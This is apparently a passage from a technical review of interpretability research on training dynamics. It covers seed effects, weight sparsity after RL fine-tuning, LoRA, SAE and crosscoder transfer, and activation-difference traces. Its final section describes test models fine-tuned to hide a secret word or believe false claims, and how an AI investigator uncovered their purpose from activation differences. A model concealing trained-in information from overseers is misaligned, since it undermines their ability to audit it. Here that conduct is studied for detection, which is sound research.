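SeedPrint examines how a model responds to random tokens, while the text classifier examines the text a model generates. Pretraining pushes every model toward the same predictions on real text, so differences in generated text should shrink. It constrains responses to random tokens much less, because strings of random tokens rarely appear in training. A linear probe can likewise keep whatever part of its initial weights the training data don't constrain. SeedPrint can also combine thousands of responses into one result for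 a model, whereas the text classifier has to classify each passage separately.

The spare rows in Pythia's token table are an extreme case of inheritance from initialization. They keep their random initial directions almost perfectly through 300 billion tokens of training, so anyone with the step-0 weights of several candidates could immediately identify the seed. But no text uses these rows, so they don't affect the activations a researcher would study. Detecting a seed is therefore no evidence that it shaped a dictionary, a probe or any other interpretability finding.

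Li, Tong and colleagues connect initialization to attention sinks, the well-known tendency of trained transformers to direct a lot of attention to the first token of a text, whatever it is. In an untrained model, the first token has no earlier tokens to average with, so its attention output varies more than those of later tokens. Rescaling the outputs to even out this variation nearly eliminated attention sinks in a small trained model and had little effect on its predictions.

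However, the rescaling stayed in place throughout training, so the experiment changed the architecture as well as the initialization. The imbalance is also the same for every seed, so if it does cause attention sinks, they come from how transformers average over tokens rather than from any particular random weights.

### Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Models that agree on familiar inputs and disagree elsewhere give better evidence that the seed can matter to interpretability. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A model could fit the training data perfectly by checking either whether the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal or whether the parentheses are properly nested. Training never included strings that distinguish the two rules, such as `)(`, which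 has equal counts but is not properly nested.

One study trained models with 18 combinations of depth, width and weight decay. For each combination, it crossed five seeds for the initial weights with three for the data order, two factors that most comparisons don't separate. All the models classified at least 99 percent of familiar strings correctly, but their behaviour varied widely on strings like `)(`.

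The comparison of initial weights and data order used three weight seeds to match the three data orders, since more seeds would have produced a wider range by chance. Changing either one often shifted accuracy on the unfamiliar strings by at least 10 percentage points, and in the most extreme cases by more than 90. The two distributions looked similar, so initial weights and data order seem to matter about equally here. An earlier study of fine-tuning BERT also found comparable effects.

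This differs from the results for Pythia, where sharing initial weights helped subliminal learning more than sharing data order did, and for generated text, where data order affected word frequencies more than initial weights did. Which of the two matters more appears to depend on what is measured.

The parentheses models also connect the seed to internal structure that interpretability researchers look for. Some models had attention heads that tracked violations of proper nesting on familiar strings, and those models usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. The heads helped predict a model's behaviour even after accounting for its depth, width and weight decay. Models with identical settings must therefore have differed in these heads, and only their two seeds varied. Someone who studied a single model could have found a nesting head and concluded that transformers solve the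 task this way, even though another seed would have produced a model without one.

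## How far fine-tuned models move from their pretrained weights

Developers seldom publish a large model's random initial weights, but they often publish the pretrained weights that fine-tuning starts from. For many open models, anyone can download the weights from before and after fine-tuning and subtract one set from the other.

### Counting unchanged weights

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured the share of weights that fine-tuning left unchanged in ten public language models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, left 6 to 15 percent unchanged. Reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model usually writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, left 68.5 to 96 percent unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86 percent of the weights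 still matched the base model after more than 8,000 training steps. In a run with PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate reasoning, the unchanged share fell during training and then levelled off near 80 percent.

The text a model learns from seems to matter more than the training algorithm. The table includes DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The paper counts it as RL.

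| Model and method | Training text | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, RL | Its own answers | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, RL | Its own answers | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SFT | Its own correct answers | 91.2% |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | Answer pairs, after SFT on similar text | 81.4% |
| Zephyr 7B, DPO | Answer pairs, without that SFT | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | Answers from elsewhere | 6.8% |

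A model needs little change to learn an answer it already gives a high probability. Explicit restraints had less effect. Adding a penalty for drifting from the base model's predictions raised the unchanged share only from 68.8 to 69.8 percent.

These percentages depend on what counts as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001. The models store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with their size. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012, so the tolerance makes no difference. Below about 0.002 the gap is smaller than the tolerance, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead used a tolerance proportional to each weight. On a different set of models, they found 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged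 after RL and 0.6 to 19 percent after SFT. RL still changed fewer weights than SFT, but in some models it changed more than the earlier percentages suggested.

### Training only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether the unchanged weights needed to be trainable at all. They first ran full RL training and recorded a mask $m$, with a 1 for each weight that had changed and a 0 for every other weight. Then they went back to the starting model and repeated the training with the same data and settings, but multiplied every gradient by the mask:

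$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\big(m\odot\nabla L(\theta_t)\big).$$

The procedure resembles the lottery ticket experiments, except that the untrained weights keep their pretrained values instead of becoming zero.

The restricted model did at least as well as the fully trained one. With PRIME, it solved 72.2 percent of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 69.8 percent for full training. With DPO, it averaged 41.9 over five tests, compared with 40.3. Chance could easily explain a 2.4-point difference on 500 problems, so the results suggest only that freezing the other weights did no harm.

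Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the two procedures produce nearly the same model because 90.5 percent of the weights agreed with PRIME and 94.0 percent with DPO, but most of that agreement is automatic. The frozen weights keep their starting values in one model, and the mask was chosen so that they have those same values in the other. If about 80 percent of the weights were frozen in the PRIME test, only about half of the trained weights ended up equal. All the weights agreed within a tolerance of 0.0001, but that is too loose to detect a one-step difference in any weight below about 0.016.

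The test also needs a mask from a finished training run, so it doesn't show that anyone could have picked the right weights beforehand. In two runs with different seeds, 60.5 percent of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7 percent expected by chance.

### Rounding hides small updates

One objection is that RL does change nearly every weight, but by too little to show up in BF16. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) calculate that a weight $w$ has to move by roughly $|w|/256$ before its BF16 value changes, which is about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. At a typical RL learning rate, one step of the Adam optimizer moves a weight by about 0.000003, so changing that BF16 value would take around 26 steps in the same direction. In their experiments, about 99 percent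 of weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99 percent kept the same BF16 value.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured the updates of a 30-billion-parameter model during RL in four number formats:

| Format | Weights that change per step |
|---|---|
| FP32 (32 bits) | 99.46% |
| FP16 (16 bits, finer than BF16) | 2.43% |
| BF16 (16 bits) | 0.61% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 0.07% |

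In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their RL training in 32-bit precision. The models performed identically, but training no longer left any weights unchanged.

The objection is right about the mechanism, but a released BF16 model does have those old values, so anyone interpreting it is studying a network in which most of the weights may be exactly the pretrained ones.

Zhu and colleagues reply that rounding can't be the whole cause either. Common training software keeps a second copy of the weights in 32 bits, where small updates accumulate even while the BF16 copy stays the same. A steady push would therefore become visible after a few dozen steps. If a weight still has its old value after thousands of steps, the pushes on it must have been extremely weak or have mostly cancelled out. (Without the 32-bit copy, rounding would simply discard the small updates.)

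The measurements by Hu and colleagues support part of this reply. The same weights tended to change repeatedly. By the tenth step, 72 to 77 percent of the weights that changed had changed before, compared with about 6 percent if the weights were chosen at random. Some of these are probably weights near a rounding boundary that flip back and forth. If a random 0.6 percent of weights changed at each step, only about 9 percent would be untouched after 400 steps.

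Why the changes occur in these places is less clear. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL models that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but trained on different data. In one attention matrix, 58 percent of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43 percent expected by chance. They attribute this overlap to the structure of the pretrained matrices. When they rotated some matrices without changing the model's function, the overlap fell to chance in those layers. But rounding makes small weights the easiest to change, and a rotation also alters which weights are small, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

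Their comparison of singular subspaces is better evidence because it doesn't depend on counting individual weights. The main directions of the weight matrices rotated much less under RL than under SFT, even in two 14-billion-parameter models with similar mathematical ability. But RL tends to use lower learning rates, which could explain some of the difference.

### Low-rank adapters

LoRA's update to the pretrained weights, $\Delta W=\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, starts at zero because the matrix $B$ is initialized to zero. At rank 8, an adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

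The random values in $A$ still affect the first step. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix. The gradient for $A$ contains $B$ as a factor, so it is zero at first, and only $B$ moves. After one step of plain gradient descent, the change is

$$\Delta W=-\eta\Big(\frac{\alpha}{r}\Big)^2\,G\,A^\top A,$$

whereas full fine-tuning would have given $-\eta G$. The factor $A^\top A$ removes everything except the part of the gradient that acts on the $r$ input directions in $A$. With 8 random directions out of 4,096, two seeds keep almost unrelated parts. Later steps can turn $A$ toward more useful directions, so the first step doesn't fix the final result.

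PiSSA initializes the adapter from the strongest singular directions of the pretrained matrix and freezes the remainder, so the full model still starts unchanged. Zhu and colleagues compared it with LoRA under RL at three ranks and three learning rates and found no clear gain. Although both adapters give the model the same function at the start, PiSSA's training often collapsed early at higher learning rates, while LoRA's stayed more stable.

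LoRA and full fine-tuning also change a matrix's singular vectors differently. Shuttleworth and colleagues examined the ten singular vectors with the largest singular values in each tuned matrix. LoRA had introduced intruder dimensions, which are singular vectors unlike any in the pretrained matrix, while full fine-tuning had slightly adjusted the existing ones. LoRA introduced no intruder dimensions when its rank was high enough, as with a rank-2,048 adapter for Llama-2-7B trained on mathematics.

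This fits the earlier example of a random matrix, in which a rank-one change of 10 percent was well above the critical size but would have been far below it if spread evenly over 1,000 directions. Xie and Alanwar tested their predicted critical sizes on 18 adapters and came within a factor of two of the measured value on 82 percent of layers. Full fine-tuning spread its change so widely that it stayed far below the critical size in every layer.

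The rank of a weight change, meaning the number of independent directions in it, can also overstate how much a model was reorganized, because even tiny changes at scattered positions can give a matrix full rank. Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL changes have over 99 percent of the maximum possible rank. Most of those directions are probably unnecessary for the task, since Zhu and colleagues cite a report that rank-one adapters can match full RL training.

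### Large changes with little benefit

Fine-tuned models don't always stay close to their pretrained weights. In *Reuse or Relearn?*, Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned image models, including several pretrained on satellite data. On three mapping benchmarks, the average relative weight change in the satellite models was 46 percent in attention layers and 49 percent in feedforward layers. The 32 strongest directions before and after training had an average overlap of 0.60. For models pretrained on ordinary photographs and tested mostly on simpler tasks, the overlap was usually close to 1.

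The satellite model CROMA was an extreme case. Fine-tuning it to identify crops from a series of images changed its attention weights by 133 percent, a change larger than the original weights. The overlap fell to 0.12, compared with about 0.03 for unrelated subspaces of that size. Full fine-tuning reached 85.6 percent accuracy, and LoRA, which changes only a few directions per matrix, reached 85.4 percent, so most of the movement in full fine-tuning was evidently not needed for accuracy. Some new directions were needed, though, since a method that could only strengthen or weaken the pretrained directions reached 73.7 percent.

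Turkoglu and colleagues also trained the same architectures from random weights. Pretraining gave only a small advantage on two benchmarks, for mapping burn scars and floods. A good score on either is therefore weak evidence that the fine-tuned model uses anything it inherited, even if its weights stayed close to the pretrained ones.

Distance in weight space is also a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues pretrained a small image classifier on two tasks, fine-tuned it on one and measured how much of the other it forgot. The sum of the absolute weight changes accounted for 34 percent of the variation in forgetting, and the largest singular value of the change accounted for 58 percent. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the base and tuned models' predictions on the fine-tuning task, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from the other.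 It accounted for 96 percent of the variation, and for 71 percent in their language models.

### When the base model's dictionary still works

Researchers often apply an SAE trained on the base model to a fine-tuned one because training a new SAE takes more work. This assumes that the fine-tuned model's activations are still made up of the same directions as the base model's.

In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. They trained one SAE on the original model's image representations and applied it to three versions fine-tuned to classify photographs.

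| Version of CLIP | CKA with original | Explained variance | Active latents preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.78 | 100% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.40 | −0.28 | 19% |
| Average of original and tuned weights | 0.83 | 0.35 | 43% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on drift | 1.00 | 0.77 | 67% |

After standard fine-tuning, the old SAE's reconstruction was worse than a vector of zeros. A simple rescaling or rotation of the representations can't be the only reason, because CKA is unaffected by either and still fell to 0.40.

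In the last row, almost no reconstruction quality is lost. This is partly because fine-tuning penalized the squared distance between the tuned and original representations of the same image. Still, a third of the active latents changed. An old dictionary can therefore describe a tuned model well and also show that something is different, which is useful for comparing the two models.

Language models can look much more stable during fine-tuning than they are. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and compared its activations before and after, both directly and through an existing SAE with 262,144 latents. These are the average cosine similarities after training on 2,000 examples for the first three tasks and 50 for the last.

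| Task | Raw activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 7 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The paper's introduction gives 0.509 instead of 0.557, possibly for a smaller dictionary.

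A cosine of 0.96 still corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, and the thresholds in the SAE amplify small differences. For example, if a latent fires only when its input exceeds 1, and fine-tuning lowers that input by about 10 percent, from 1.05 to 0.95, the latent's activation falls from 1.05 to zero.

A change in the latents doesn't show that the old SAE failed, because latents should change if the model does, and the cosine between latents doesn't measure reconstruction. Random changes of the same size to the activations would provide a baseline, since they would also push some latents across their thresholds. The study started from an instruction-tuned model and used an SAE trained on that model, so it measures a second round of fine-tuning rather than the larger step from a base model to a chat model.

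Researchers can check directly whether a dictionary transfers by running the same texts through the pretrained and fine-tuned models and comparing the SAE's explained variance on each. No single weight distance is enough to determine this. The comparison should include a random dictionary, because it can also explain much of the variance. Even a good reconstruction doesn't show that each latent has kept its meaning, so researchers also have to look at the texts on which the latent fires in each model.

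### Findings that belong to the base model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, applied an SAE trained before fine-tuning to a Qwen model fine-tuned on 817 mathematics problems. The 100 latents that changed most accounted for 25 percent of the total change. Removing the most-changed latents quickly lowered accuracy on mathematics, while removing random ones had little effect. The paper concludes that fine-tuning mainly changed a small set of features tied to mathematical ability.

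But Qwen could already do mathematics before this training. The latents that changed most may be the ones that were already most active on mathematics problems, and most random latents hardly fire on such problems. Removing the same latents from the model before fine-tuning would help to settle this. If accuracy fell just as much, that would mean the latents were already important in the original Qwen and fine-tuning changed only their strength.

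Comparing against the base model also works for probes. If a probe detects drug names with 93 percent accuracy in a medical model and 91 percent in its base, fine-tuning accounts for at most two points of that score. Reporting only the 93 percent would also attribute the base model's 91 points to fine-tuning.

Running the method on both models is harder with dictionaries. An SAE trained only on the base model has no latent for a direction that first appeared during fine-tuning, so it will tend to represent every change as a change in old features. Training a separate SAE on each model could make many latents look new even if fine-tuning had changed nothing, because two SAEs with different seeds can share fewer than half of their latents. Starting the second SAE from the first would keep the latents matched, but a latent might then look unchanged only because the second round of training barely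 moved it.

### Crosscoders and false new latents

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by training one dictionary on two models at once. It reads the activations of both models on the same text and produces a single sparse code, with activation $f_j$ for latent $j$. Each latent has two decoder vectors, one per model:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}}.$$

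If a latent's base vector has length zero and its chat vector doesn't, it seems natural to conclude that fine-tuning created the concept. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that this conclusion is often wrong. The problem comes from the sparsity penalty in the original crosscoder, which is proportional to

$$\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big).$$

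First, the penalty can erase a weak contribution. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.3 to the base model's, and the penalty has a weight of 0.8. If the true length in one model is $c$ and the crosscoder reconstructs a length $m$, the loss from that model is $(c-m)^2+0.8m$. This loss is lowest at $m=c-0.4$, or at zero if $c$ is below 0.4. The crosscoder therefore gives the concept a length of 0.6 in the chat model and zero in the base model. The latent looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the concept at 30 percent of the chat model's strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

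Second, the crosscoder can split one shared concept into two latents, which Minder and colleagues call latent decoupling. For a concept of length 1 in both models, a single shared latent incurs a penalty of $1+1=2$. One latent used only for the chat model and another used only for the base model also incur a total penalty of $1+1=2$. Because the loss is the same either way, the outcome may depend on the random initialization, as it did for SAEs with several equally good dictionaries. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in practice, with one latent for each model and a cosine of 1 between their vectors.

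Their test for false new latents, Latent Scaling, finds how much of a supposedly new latent would best help to reconstruct the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\rVert^2.$$

The same fit on the chat model gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio $\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ near zero means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the ratio would be 0.3. Fitting the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reveals shrinkage, and fitting the part it did reconstruct reveals decoupling.

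Of the crosscoders trained on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the one with the original penalty had 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model. Many of these were about as present in the base model's reconstruction as ordinary shared latents, and others showed clear shrinkage. Another group's crosscoders, trained with the same kind of penalty, had similar problems, which suggests that the cause is the loss rather than an unlucky seed.

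The proposed correction is BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents instead of penalizing the length of decoder vectors. This removes the pressure to shrink weak contributions to zero. It also discourages splitting a concept, since that would use up two of the allowed active latents instead of one. With this change, the latents that seemed specific to the chat model showed almost no shrinkage or decoupling. They included latents for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. The comparison covers only one layer, so a concept missing from the base model at that layer could still be present at another.

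### Small changes that carry a readable trace

A fine-tuned model can stay close to its base in almost every way and still contain clear evidence of its fine-tuning data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through models before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over all the texts.

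Averaging the change in activations over many texts can reveal a small constant shift. Suppose activations have a length of 100, and fine-tuning adds two vectors: one of length 2 that is the same for every text, and one of length 10 whose direction is unrelated from text to text. On a single text, the activations before and after fine-tuning have a cosine of about 0.995, and the constant part is hard to find. Over 10,000 texts, the average of the varying parts has a length of about $10/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.1$, while the constant part still has a length of 2.

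They interpreted the average difference by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model name the word a vector stands for, and by adding it to the tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. For a Qwen model that had learned a preference for cats from number sequences, the subliminal learning set-up, the first method produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For a model trained on risky financial advice, the second made the model answer a request for a joke with advice about high-growth stocks.

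The full test covered 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose such as treating a false claim as true or hiding a secret word. A separate language model was asked to identify that purpose. Given the activation differences and five questions to put to each model, it identified the broad purpose for 91 percent of them. With the differences but no questions, it succeeded for 82 percent. Without the differences, it succeeded for 39 percent, even with 50 questions.

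The trace seems to be a kind of overfitting. The documents in a narrow training set all share a topic, so a model can lower its loss by favoring that topic before it has processed any text. When the researchers replaced the tuned models' activations along the shifted direction with the base model's, the tuned models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, but the Llama and Qwen models became better at predicting ordinary text.

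More varied training data weakened the trace, as expected if overfitting is the cause. Adding just one ordinary web text for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced it substantially. With equal numbers of each, the investigator's average grade no longer exceeded the grade for naming the broad topic. The side effects varied. A small Llama model, for example, lost the trace quickly but also learned the intended false facts less well. General chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace of this kind. A method that easily identifies what a narrowly trained test model has learned may therefore fail on an ordinary chat model.
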